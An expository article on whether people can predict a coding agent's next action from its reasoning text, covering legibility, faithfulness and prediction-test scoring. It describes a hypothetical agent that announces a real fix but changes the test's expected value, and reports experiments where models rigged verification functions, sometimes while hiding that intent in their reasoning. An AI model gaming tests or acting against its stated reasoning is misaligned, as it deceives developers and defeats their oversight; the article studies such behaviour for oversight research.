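# Can people predict an AI agent's next action from its stated reasoning?

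## What it means for an agent's behaviour to be legible

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly observes, reasons and acts through tools until it finishes a task. A coding agent, for instance, reads and edits a program's files and runs its tests. Many agents write out some reasoning in ordinary language before they act. Researchers call this the model's chain of thought, or reasoning text, and the agent's human collaborators read it to anticipate what the agent will do next. An agent's behaviour is legible to a collaborator to the extent that the collaborator can predict it. How much the reasoning text helps is an open question, and the answer depends on how closely the text follows the process that produces the action and on how the reader interprets it.

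Longer runs have made the question more pressing. *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*, a 2026 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, says that commercial agents now work for hours or even days on a task. It argues that existing methods use the resulting logs mostly to measure outcomes, so a benchmark shows whether the agent succeeded but not what it did on the way. Someone working with an agent has to decide during the run whether to step in, and that decision depends on a guess about what the agent will do next.

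### The agent loop

*When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents err and recover, puts the loop into compact notation. The user sets a goal $g$. At step $t$ the agent writes reasoning $r_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as a program's output or an error message. The time-ordered record up to that point is the trace, $\tau_{\le t}$. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and the trace:

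$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for getting from a situation to an action.

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The test checks an order of three items at 1.99 each with a 20% discount. The total should be 4.78, but the shop's function returns 4.77. The agent reads the function and writes its reasoning text: "The function rounds each item after the discount, so 1.592 becomes 1.59 three times and the total loses a cent. Rounding once, after the sum, gives 4.78." It then announces its next action, which is its stated decision: "I will move the rounding to after the sum." Finally, it sends its editing tool a command that replaces two lines in the file `billing.py`. This command is the action, and it is the only part of the step that changes anything. The step ends there, and the next one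 begins with the new test result.

The agent's stated decision and its action are separate outputs, produced one after the other, and nothing in the loop forces them to agree. The agent could write the same announcement and then change the test's expected value from 4.78 to 4.77, and the test would pass. A developer who approves the edit because of the announcement is treating the decision and the action as the same thing.

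Models do take this kind of shortcut. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, an explainer for general readers, reproduces two cases from experiments by Baker and colleagues. In the first, the model's reasoning text contained a plan to make a verification function always return true, and the model did so. In the second, researchers had penalised such plans in the reasoning text during training. The model's reasoning text discussed legitimate-looking repairs, but the model still emptied out the test. A reader would have predicted the tampering only in the first case.

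In this formula, the agent draws its action from a distribution, so the same trace can lead to different actions, and even a reader who knew $\pi$ perfectly could only name the most likely one. The formula includes reasoning only up to step $t$. A collaborator who also reads $r_{t+1}$ as the agent writes it has more information, but this helps her only if it narrows the range of likely actions.

### Cockpits and teams

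People wanted to predict what automated systems would do long before language models existed. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years of research with crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then an unusually automated aircraft. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft in general but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload, crew errors and their ability to manage the flight. Building on Wiener's work, Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, listed the questions pilots asked when they described incidents, including "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and what it would do next.

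Woods and Sarter take the name for the underlying problem from earlier work by Sarter, Woods and Billings. An automation surprise is a situation in which the autoflight system does something, or fails to do something, that the crew did not expect. It starts quietly. A pilot makes an entry in the wrong mode, or the system changes mode by itself on the basis of its internal logic and its sensor readings. From then on the crew's picture of what the system is going to do differs from what it is set up to do, and for a while nothing shows. Then the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour and not from the displays, which could leave too little time to recover. The potential for surprise was greatest where three conditions came together:

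- the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its human partner;
- the user has gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations;
- the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do.

A coding agent meets the first condition by design, and most of its users probably meet the second. Reasoning text could change the third, since an agent that writes paragraphs about its plans gives far more feedback than a mode label on a cockpit display. But cockpit displays also showed data about the state of the automation, and crews still missed the mismatch. Woods and Sarter drew on interviews, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, so their evidence shows that these breakdowns recur, but not how often. They add that most had no significant consequences. Their research is closer to long deployments than much of the laboratory work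 on language models, because it concerns professionals using the same system in their daily work. It is less comparable in the range of possible actions, since a flight system has a limited set of modes and a coding agent can write any command.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) turned such findings into general requirements in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. People who carry out a task together must agree to work together, be able to redirect one another, maintain common ground (the knowledge and assumptions they share) and be mutually predictable. Predictability matters because people can plan their own part of a closely linked task only if they know fairly accurately what the others will do. Skilled teams achieve it through shared knowledge and through their own habits of coordination, which they develop by working together for a long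 time. Organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures to make people predictable instead.

Klein and colleagues noted that a machine agent that adapts more readily may become harder to predict, a problem that is more acute with today's agents. They proposed that agents make their targets, intentions and upcoming actions obvious to the people who supervise them. They also warned that signals take time to send and read, and that a stream of low-level messages can hide the important one. An agent may write several pages before a two-line edit and still leave the developer unsure what it is about to do.

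### Legible and predictable motion

The mathematical treatment of legibility comes from robotics. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) bases its definitions on two inferences that people make about one another. Someone who sees a colleague pour beans into a grinder infers that she wants coffee, and someone who knows that she wants coffee expects her to go to the grinder. Legible motion supports the first inference, from action to goal, by letting an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion supports the second, from goal to action, by matching what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

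The journal version, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, writes both as functions. Let a robot's hand start at $S$, pass through $Q$ and end at a goal $G$, and let $\xi$ stand for its path. The motion is legible if the observer's goal inference $I_L$ gives the right answer from the first part of the path alone, and more legible the earlier this happens. It is predictable if the path the observer expects, $I_P$, is the path the robot takes:

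$$I_L(\xi_{S \to Q}) = G \qquad\qquad I_P(G) = \xi_{S \to G}$$

To compute these, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects efficiency. A cost function $C$ stands for what the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, for example the length of the path. The expected path is then the cheapest one, and a path's predictability score is $\exp(-C[\xi])$. For the goal inference, the observer weighs the candidate goals by Bayes' rule, $P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(\xi_{S \to Q} \mid G)\,P(G)$, where

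$$P(\xi_{S \to Q} \mid G) \propto \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}])\int \exp(-C[\xi_{Q \to G}])}{\int \exp(-C[\xi_{S \to G}])}$$

The integrals run over all paths between the two points. The first part of a path counts as evidence for a goal when continuing from $Q$ to that goal makes the whole trip hardly longer than going there directly.

A small calculation shows that a path can be more legible but less predictable than another. Suppose a green and a red object are close together, each 10 units from the hand, and we count only the shortest path in each integral. If the hand heads straight for the green object, after 4 units it has 6 to go to green and 6.5 to red. Going to red would make the whole path only half a unit longer than necessary, so an observer with no prior preference gives green a probability of about 62%. If the hand swings away from the red object first, after 4 units it has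 6.5 to go to green and 7.75 to red, and the probability of green rises to about 78%. But the whole path to green is now 10.5 units long, and its predictability score falls to about 60% of the direct path's score. The observer learns more about the goal from the detour because it departs from the path she would expect the hand to take to that goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested novices who watched a simulated point, a two-armed robot and a human, and found that legibility and predictability conflict in practice as well as in theory. Some unpredictability was often necessary to convey intent, but too much confused observers and lowered their confidence in what the robot was doing. Researchers have since extended legibility from single movements to sequences of decisions. Li (2026), in *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems*, reviews this work and cites an online guessing game by Faria and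 colleagues. Players identified an agent's goal 85% of the time when it acted legibly and 70% of the time when it acted optimally. They took 15.67 seconds on average with the legible agent and 18.22 seconds with the optimal one.

These results come from trials in which the observer picks from a short list of goals, the goal stays fixed, and the trial ends in seconds. A long coding run does not meet these conditions. Li names changing goals and environments that the observer can only partly see as unsolved problems for existing methods. The developer at the shop faces both. Unlike the robot's observer, she knows the overall goal, because she set it. She still has to make both inferences, first working out the agent's current sub-goal and then what the agent will do about it. She can also read the agent's own account of the sub-goal, something the robot's observer does not have.

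### Legible to whom, from what, and how far ahead

For an agent that writes, legibility needs a broader definition than in robotics. It is how well a given collaborator, with given information, can predict what the agent will do. Legibility therefore depends on the collaborator, the information they have and how far ahead they are predicting, as well as on the agent. A claim that an agent "is legible" is incomplete unless it specifies all of these.

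Legibility also depends on the reader. The developer who wrote `billing.py` might predict the edit from the words "loses a cent" alone, while a colleague in her first week needs the whole explanation. Dragan and Srinivasa ran into the same difficulty, and finding the cost function that each observer has in mind remained a key challenge for them.

Researchers disagree about what information makes an agent's behaviour legible. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), which derives design goals for tools that show people what coding agents are doing, recommends representing a run through observable actions instead of the agent's own narrative. The argument for this is that logged actions did happen, whereas the agent's description of them may be wrong. But the log covers only past actions, which limits its use for prediction. In the example, the log before the edit shows that the agent ran a test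 and opened a file, which is equally consistent with repairing the function and changing the test. At that point, only the reasoning text gives evidence about which the agent will choose. If that text is unreliable, the reader may predict better from the log and some experience of the agent, but only a test can show which source gives better predictions.

Later actions are harder to predict than the next one because the action at step $t+2$ depends on the observation at step $t+1$, which does not exist yet when the reader makes her prediction. Suppose the agent moves the rounding as announced, and a second test, which checks the item prices printed on receipts, now fails. The developer predicted the edit correctly but may not know whether the agent will undo it, round separately for the receipt or change the second test. To predict two steps ahead, she has to predict how the program will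 behave as well as what the agent will do. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) criticises current supervision because people approve one action at a time without seeing how their approval affects what follows. Accurate prediction of the next action is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict the agent's next hour of work, and weaker still for an agent that changes over months of use.

### Readability, faithfulness and coverage

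Several properties of reasoning text are similar to legibility, and papers name them inconsistently. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines "legibility" for its graders as whether a person can follow the text, based on its grammar, its vocabulary, how understandable the reasoning is, and whether it is in the language of the prompt. Readability is a better word for this, because a reader can follow a text perfectly and still predict the wrong action. The graders score coverage separately, as whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. A grader who has only the text can judge coverage by asking whether someone could use it to reach the same output. Under these rules, a text in the wrong language can score zero for readability and full marks for coverage.

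Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Tekofsky explains that this is hard to check because a complete record of the process would be a printout of all the network's internal activity, which nobody could read. She contrasts faithfulness with monitorability, in the sense of being able to predict what a model will do from its stated reasoning. Monitorability in this sense is legibility when the information available to the observer is the reasoning text. It has the advantage that predictions can be checked against the model's behaviour.

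Simulatability is how accurately an observer can predict a model's outputs. It is the concept closest to legibility and the easiest to score, typically by comparing predictions made with and without an explanation. But a high score on separate questions does not show how well the observer would predict actions in the middle of a run, where each action changes the situation for the next.

The test-repairing agent can show each property in isolation.

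| Property present | What happens | Why the others are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | The agent writes in clear English that it will move the rounding. It then changes the test's expected value, because that is the quickest way to a pass. | The text does not reflect the process, contains no argument for the actual edit, and leads the developer to the wrong prediction. |
| Faithfulness | The agent writes only "cf. 14, same". It is in fact reusing a repair from step 14, and the note reflects that. | The developer cannot follow the note, which leaves out nearly all the reasoning, and she cannot tell which edit will follow. |
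| Coverage | The agent writes a full derivation of the rounding repair in a language the developer does not know. It had settled on the repair before it began to write. | The derivation did not produce the edit, and the developer can neither follow it nor predict from it. |
| Legibility | The agent writes nothing. After weeks of working with it, the developer knows that it runs the whole test suite after every edit, and she predicts that it will do so now. | There is no text that could be readable, faithful or complete. |

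Pure cases like these are probably rare, and the properties often support one another, but evidence for one does not establish another. A study that finds reasoning text clear and complete has not shown that people can predict the agent's actions from it. Someone who predicts well from an unfaithful text is relying on a regularity that may fail when circumstances change.

### From decision process to prediction

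When a collaborator predicts an action from reasoning text, she relies on a chain:

decision process → reasoning text → stated decision → action → reader's prediction

The last arrow stands for a comparison between her prediction and the action, not for order in time, since she makes the prediction before the action. Each link can fail in a different way.

Reasoning text is unfaithful to the decision process when it leaves out what drove the decision or gives a reason that played no part in it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes this as a common concern about research that relies on such text, so it also searches the model's internal activity for beliefs the text doesn't state. Its findings are fairly encouraging, because in repeated games of cooperation and defection, the beliefs in the reasoning text tended to precede the action. But these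 games allow only two moves, so an agent's next action is easier to predict than when it works in a folder full of code.

Reasoning text can leave out whether a statement expresses a belief or a goal. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people predict one another from beliefs and desires, and that the same content has very different consequences depending on whether it is believed or desired. If the agent writes "the test file is editable", the developer needs to know whether this is an observation about the folder or the beginning of a plan. Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim, which would keep a running record of an AI system's relevant beliefs, goals and similar states. Reasoning text looks like such a log, but its entries may be incomplete or mislabelled.

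An agent's stated decision can fail to follow from its reasoning text. For example, the agent might argue at length for rounding after the sum and then announce that it will store all prices in tenths of a cent. Measures of readability and coverage can miss this failure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* specifies that neither of its scores measures consistency between the reasoning and the final answer.

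An agent may do something other than what it announced, such as editing the test after saying it would move the rounding. A vague statement also makes the agent's action hard to predict, even if the action is consistent with it. "I will fix the rounding" could describe many edits, including some that the developer would reject.

The remaining failure is the reader's. She may skim the reasoning, misunderstand it, or fill its gaps by assuming the agent would do what she usually does. Klein and colleagues observe that people often predict teammates successfully by asking what they themselves would do, but that this usually does not work with artificial agents. The developer would never change a test's expected value to make the test pass, so it may not occur to her that the agent could.

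A wrong prediction does not show which link failed. Readers can also ignore the text and predict correctly from experience, so a correct prediction is not evidence that every link worked. To locate a failure, researchers have to test the links separately. They can compare what the agent says with what it does, edit the reasoning text to see whether the action changes, or look for the decision in the model's internal activity before the words appear.

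## How a prediction test is built and scored

The most direct way to measure legibility is to stop an agent just before it acts and ask a collaborator what it will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested simpler models in a similar way, using two kinds of test that Doshi-Velez and Kim had outlined in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the model's output for a changed input. Both tests can be used on agents, but an agent's actions are harder to score than a classifier's labels.

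### Stopping the agent before it acts

A forward test of the online shop's coding agent could run as follows:

1. The researcher picks the stopping points without looking at the actions that follow. One of them falls after the agent has written its reasoning about the lost cent and before its editing tool receives a command.
2. The developer sees the history, which consists of the goal, the earlier actions and the output of each. In one condition she also sees the reasoning text that the agent has just written.
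3. She names the action she expects and states how probable it is, for example "it will move the rounding, 80%".
4. The researcher reveals the action and scores the prediction.

A prediction is correct if it matches what the agent does next, even if that action is a mistake. If a developer predicts that the agent will fix the code correctly and it edits the test instead, the prediction is wrong. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026), which trains agents to predict their own tool calls, scores each prediction against the call the agent then made.

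The researcher has to decide how much of the agent's reasoning to withhold in the control condition. Removing only the latest passage measures how much that passage helps someone who has read the earlier reasoning. If the researcher removes all the reasoning since the start of the run, the test measures how much the reasoning helps in total, and the difference between conditions will probably be larger.

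The same person can also make predictions both before and after seeing explanations. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, users studied 16 examples of a model's behaviour and predicted its output on new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the output on the same new inputs again. This design cancels out differences between people and between items. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but seeing the examples a second time may also help. Adding a group that reviews the examples without explanations would separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the review.

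In a counterfactual test, the developer sees the whole step, including the edit. The researcher then changes the situation, for instance by making `billing.py` read-only, and asks the developer what the agent would do. It might change the file's permissions, edit the test, or stop and ask for help. The agent's announcement that it will move the rounding is no longer enough to predict its action, so the developer has to work out from the text what the decision depended on. The researcher then runs the agent in the changed situation to check the prediction.

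The forward test is closer to supervising a run, when the developer needs to know what the agent will do next, while the counterfactual test is closer to deciding whether to give the agent a similar task later. Recent work on language models' explanations, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), often uses the counterfactual test.

### What counts as the same action

A test can score a prediction on whether it gets the tool, the exact command, or the command's effect right, and this choice can greatly change the result. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that speeds agents up by launching a tool call before the model has finished reasoning. After the model writes one token (a word or part of a word), the system forces a copy of the model to write out a tool call immediately, and later compares this guess with the call the model makes. On GAIA, a set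 of questions that need tools such as web search, the early guess named the right tool 98.3% of the time but had the exact arguments, such as the wording of the search query, 7.6% of the time.

Qwen3-32B was predicting its own actions here, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a person would do. They do show that the same predictions can be counted as almost all right or almost all wrong, depending on the scoring rule.

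Scoring predictions by tool alone or by exact command would not suit the developer at the shop. Moving the rounding and changing the test's expected value both use the editing tool, so scoring by tool would treat the honest repair and the tampering as the same action. Scoring by exact command would mark her wrong if she predicted the right repair but the agent chose a different variable name. She cares about the effect of the action: which file changes, and whether the function or the test is different afterwards. Scoring effects takes judgement, so the researcher should write down the categories before anyone makes a prediction. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to count near misses as hits when the predictor was shown the agent's reasoning.

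*Speculate While You Reason* gives a prediction no credit for the wrong tool and partial credit for the right tool with similar arguments. This suits the paper's goal of running tool calls early, but arguments that differ by only a few letters can have very different effects, such as deleting `billing/` instead of `build/`.

### Gain and normalized gain

Accuracy with the reasoning text is not enough to show that the text helped, because the developer may have predicted just as well without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure simulatability gain, the difference between the two accuracies. They also introduce normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which divides the gain by the largest improvement that was possible:

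$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}} \qquad\qquad \text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose the developer is right at 60 of 100 stops without the reasoning text and at 70 of 100 with it. The gain is $0.70 - 0.60 = 0.10$. Her errors fell from 40 to 30, so the NSG is $0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25$. An increase in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.925 gives the same NSG, although the gain is only 0.025. An NSG of 1 means the text made every prediction correct, 0 means it made no difference on average, and a negative value means it made predictions less accurate. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions, with other models as predictors, and found a positive average NSG for all 18.

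Both measures show only the net effect of the text. A rise from 60 to 70 correct predictions could mean that the text corrected 10 errors and caused none, or that it corrected 25 and caused 15. The agent in the second case is much more dangerous to work with. If each reader makes a prediction at every stop both with and without the text, the researcher can report the errors corrected and the errors caused separately.

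Small tests also give uncertain results. With 100 independent predictions in each condition, the 95% confidence interval around a gain of 0.10 runs from about −0.03 to 0.23. Stops taken from a single run are not independent, which makes the interval wider. NSG is especially unstable when the baseline is high. At a baseline of 95 out of 100, two more correct predictions raise NSG by 0.40.

### Why confidence needs a score too

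A prediction test should record how confident people are as well as what they predict, because a developer's confidence affects whether she checks an edit before approving it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict a model's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised mean confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

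A five-point scale can reveal such a mismatch, but a stated probability lets the researcher put a number on it. The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If $p_i$ is the probability the reader gives to her prediction at stop $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong, then over $N$ stops

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

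Lower is better. Here is the developer again, with one of two levels of confidence after reading the reasoning text:

| Condition | Correct predictions | Stated probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning text | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| With it, confidence matches accuracy | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| With it, confidence too high | 70% | 95% | 0.27 |

In the last row, each correct prediction scores $(0.95 - 1)^2 = 0.0025$ and each wrong one scores $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, so the average is $0.7 \times 0.0025 + 0.3 \times 0.9025 \approx 0.27$. Her accuracy and NSG are the same as in the row above, but her score is worse than it was without the text and worse than the 0.25 she would get by writing "50%" every time. A developer who is 95% sure may well approve the edit without reading it, and her prediction would be wrong three times in ten.

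The reader also gets her best expected score by stating her probability honestly. If the true chance that she is right is $q$ and she states $p$, her expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $p = q$. In the simple version, a reader who may name any action can exploit the scoring by naming an absurd one and giving it 0%. The researcher can prevent this by fixing a list of possible actions, having the reader divide 100% among them, and adding up the squared errors for the whole list.

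Confidence helps a supervisor only if it is higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. In the GAIA runs by Bai and colleagues, the copied model gave an average probability of 0.90 to the tool names it got right and 0.46 to those it got wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning. On a set of customer-service tasks where the model did not reason first, both averages were about 0.98, so confidence did not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

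### Lucky guesses and the agent's own randomness

Every report of accuracy should include the score for always guessing the most common action. If an agent runs the tests after every edit, 55 of the 100 stops might come just before a test run. Someone who has seen neither the task nor the agent's reasoning could then score 55% by always answering "it will run the tests". The developer's 60% without the reasoning text is only five points higher. Similarly, a tool-name accuracy of 98.3% means little without knowing how often "web search" was the right answer.

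In counterfactual tests, a predictor can make a different lazy guess, that the model will do the same as before. Hong and Roth measure how often a predictor repeats the model's original answer, and call this anchoring. Hase and Bansal made the guess useless by choosing changed inputs so that the model's output stayed the same in half the cases. They also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so that a predictor could not succeed by working out the true answer and assuming the model would give it. For agents, however, accuracy on a balanced set of test runs, edits and deletions shows whether the predictor can tell these actions apart, but not how accurate the predictor would be in ordinary work, where deletions are rare.

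The comparison condition matters as much as the mix of actions. Mayne and colleagues normally let the predictor see the model's original answer even when they withhold the explanation. As a check, they also tried a baseline in which the predictor saw only the new question. Within the Qwen 3 family, the smallest model had the lowest NSG against the usual baseline but the highest improvement against the alternative one. It gave nearly the same answer to every question, so seeing any of its answers helped the predictor a lot, even without an explanation. Similarly, if the baseline in a test of an agent withholds past actions along with the reasoning text, improvement that comes from seeing the actions will be wrongly attributed to the text.

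The agent's randomness limits how accurately any reader can predict its actions. Suppose that over many reruns from the same point, the coding agent repairs the function 80% of the time and changes the test 20% of the time. The best strategy is to always predict "repair", which is right 80% of the time. If every stop were like this, the developer could raise her accuracy from 0.60 to at most 0.80, for an NSG of 0.50. An NSG of 0.25 would be half the maximum.

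Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling for two models by sampling many answers to each question and computing the accuracy of a hypothetical predictor that always picks the most common answer. The highest possible NSG was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with a measured 35.6%, and 91.0% for gemma-3-27B-it, compared with a measured 34.9%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from something other than inconsistent answers.

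With an agent, the ceiling on a reader's score depends on where the rerun starts. An agent rerun from before its reasoning may reason its way to a different action each time, while starting after the reasoning, with the text held fixed, may remove most of that variation. The rerun has to start after the reasoning if the reader saw it and before the reasoning if not. Otherwise, a reader who saw the reasoning could score above the ceiling. Each rerun also has to start with the same files and the same state of any outside services, which is simple for a folder of code but may be impossible if the agent has just sent an email.

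### Reasoning text that announces the action

Forward tests are weaker the closer to the action the reasoning is cut off, because the agent may have already said what it will do. The shop's agent ends its reasoning with "I will move the rounding to after the sum", so a developer who copies this into her answer will usually be right. Her success shows that the agent tends to do what it announces, but not that the earlier reasoning helped her predict the action.

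Bai and colleagues repeated the forced guess at several points in the model's reasoning on GAIA, and their results suggest how large the effect can be. Exact-argument accuracy rose from 7.6% at the start to 61.0% when the model had written 80% of its reasoning, and to 97.5% at the end. Some of that last increase may come from the model still working out the search query, but some is probably copying. The 97.5% accuracy helps a supervisor only if she has time to act before the call, which by then is at most seconds away.

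Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a correction for this problem in explanations of single answers. They say that an explanation leaks if an observer can name the model's output from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. Leaking is normal. By their estimate, human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one set of questions and 97% in another. They therefore keep the leaking cases, compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two:

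$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages the accuracy gain where the reasoning text reveals the action and the gain where it doesn't, giving the two equal weight. Suppose the text reveals the action at 80 of 100 stops, where it raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.95, and at the other 20 it raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65. The ordinary gain is 0.29, mostly from the 80 stops where the text reveals the action, while LAS is $(0.35 + 0.05)/2 = 0.20$. For an agent, the two separate gains are more informative than their average, because a developer can use the second to estimate how much she will learn from the reasoning when the agent has not yet announced its action.

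Another remedy is to cut the text before the agent announces its action, or at several points, and plot accuracy against how early the reader had to predict. This resembles the robotics definition of legibility, which favours motion that reveals the goal early. Cutting can also be difficult, since an agent may state its decision in the first sentence and spend the rest of the text defending it.

### Choosing the changed situations

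A counterfactual test avoids this kind of copying, but its result depends heavily on which changes the researcher makes. In Hong and Roth's study, people's accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% on one type of changed question to 82% on another. Mayne and colleagues list three mistakes in earlier work.

Many studies alter only one feature at a time, so they can't show whether an explanation captures how features work together. In the shop example, raising the discount from 20% to 25% would test almost nothing, but changing both the discount and the number of items might show whether the agent's choice depends on the size of the rounding error.

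Some researchers change the input in irrelevant or incoherent ways, by inserting random words or letting a language model rewrite the question freely. When Mayne and colleagues applied one existing method to breast cancer patients' records, it produced combinations that made no medical sense. A model's response to an impossible patient is weak evidence of how it decides about real ones.

If the new situation is too far from the original, the test measures outside knowledge, because the predictor needs facts that aren't in the explanation. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The method is clear from the explanation, but the predictor still has to guess what weight the model would assign to a dollar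 bill.

They instead use real records as counterfactuals. For each patient or employee in a dataset, they look for another who differs in at most two features, and they ensure the chosen records include both possible true answers. This keeps the changes realistic and small. When they allowed larger differences for one model, NSG fell, as one would expect if an explanation describes the model's behaviour only near the original case.

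Agent tasks have no such ready-made neighbours. A company's archive of past tasks might supply some, but two bugs in different parts of a program differ in far more than two features, and most of those features have no agreed list of values. All of the main results also concern a choice between two answers, whereas an agent's next command is closer to free text, which Mayne and colleagues describe as an open problem.

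### From one step to a long run

Even a perfectly designed one-step test says little about longer stretches. If the developer predicts each action correctly 90% of the time and her errors are independent, the chance that she gets ten in a row is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If a person predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, and the predictions are independent, her chance of getting 50 steps in a row right is about half a percent. To have a 90% chance of predicting ten steps in a row, she would need to be right about 99% of the time on each.

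Prediction errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the agent behaves exactly as expected in nine runs out of ten and bizarrely throughout the tenth. One-step accuracy is 90%, and so is the chance of ten correct predictions in a row. If the predictor instead gets exactly one action in every ten wrong, one-step accuracy is still 90%, but the chance of ten correct predictions in a row is zero. One-step accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher should follow whole runs and record where the errors fall.

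This calculation is also generous because it lets the developer see each result before she predicts the next step. But she may not need to predict every action. If she is about to leave the agent alone for an hour, she might only want to know whether it will modify any test file before she returns. A researcher can ask her for the probability of this at the start of a run and compute a Brier score at the end. This gives one data point per run instead of dozens, and a score from one month may not hold after the agent or the developer has changed.

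### Rating the text instead

Prediction tests are slow, and a faster alternative is to have a model read the reasoning text and judge its quality. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* does this with a prompt that any capable language model can follow. The model scores the text from 0 to 4 on readability and on coverage. For readability, 0 means the text is gibberish or in the wrong language, 2 means some parts make sense and others do not, and 4 means everything is easy to follow. For coverage, 0 means the text contains none of the necessary reasoning, 2 means several important parts are missing, and 4 means nothing is missing.

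The prompt includes worked examples about a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. A text that mentions only the need to take the square root of 25 gets 4 for readability but 2 for coverage because it leaves out where the 25 came from.

To check the rater, the researchers damaged good reasoning texts. Encoding the words or replacing them with nonsense lowered the readability scores, and removing paragraphs lowered the coverage scores. They then rated five models on difficult problems in science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and every model averaged above 95% of the maximum on both scales. When a smaller model did the rating, the readability score of one model, Qwen3 235B, fell from 97.3% to 93.6%.

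These scales don't test whether anyone can predict the output. In another of the triangle examples, the text contains a derivation of the correct answer, 5, followed by a claim that 5 is wrong and a calculation using a made-up law that gives 2.92. A reader who had to predict the model's final answer from this text would say 2.92, but the model answers 5. Under the rules, the text still earns full marks on both scales because it includes the necessary reasoning and a person can follow it.

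The ratings also cover only problems that the model solved, so that a model's confusion on problems it can't solve would not lower its scores. But predictions are most useful to someone supervising an agent when the agent faces a problem it can't solve. The paper states that its scores do not measure faithfulness and do not replace tests against models that try to evade a monitor.

People's ratings of explanations may also be a poor substitute for a prediction test. Hase and Bansal asked users to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On text, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so a modest link remains possible. The study used explanations of small classifiers, and the results may differ for an agent's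 reasoning text.

Automatic ratings can cover every step of a run that lasts for days, whereas a prediction test interrupts someone at each stop. A sudden drop in readability or coverage would be a good reason to run a prediction test at that point, but consistently high scores don't justify skipping one.

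## Experiments in which people predict what a model will do

Since at least 2018, researchers have asked people to predict what an AI model will do and checked whether explanations improve the predictions. The improvement is usually small or uncertain. Hong and Roth's experiment is the most similar of these to a developer reading an agent's reasoning, because its explanations were paragraphs a language model wrote about its own answers.

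### Predicting GPT-4's answers to changed questions

Hong and Roth chose 50 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a collection of questions that take several facts to answer, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They recorded the answers and explanations of GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, and paired each question with follow-up questions that changed it in seven different ways. GPT-4 wrote some of the explanations before it answered and others afterward. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. For each follow-up, they guessed whether GPT-4 would answer yes or no, rated their confidence, and gave their reasons. They could not decline to guess. They saw the original question and GPT-4's answer in the first phase, and the explanation as well in the second.

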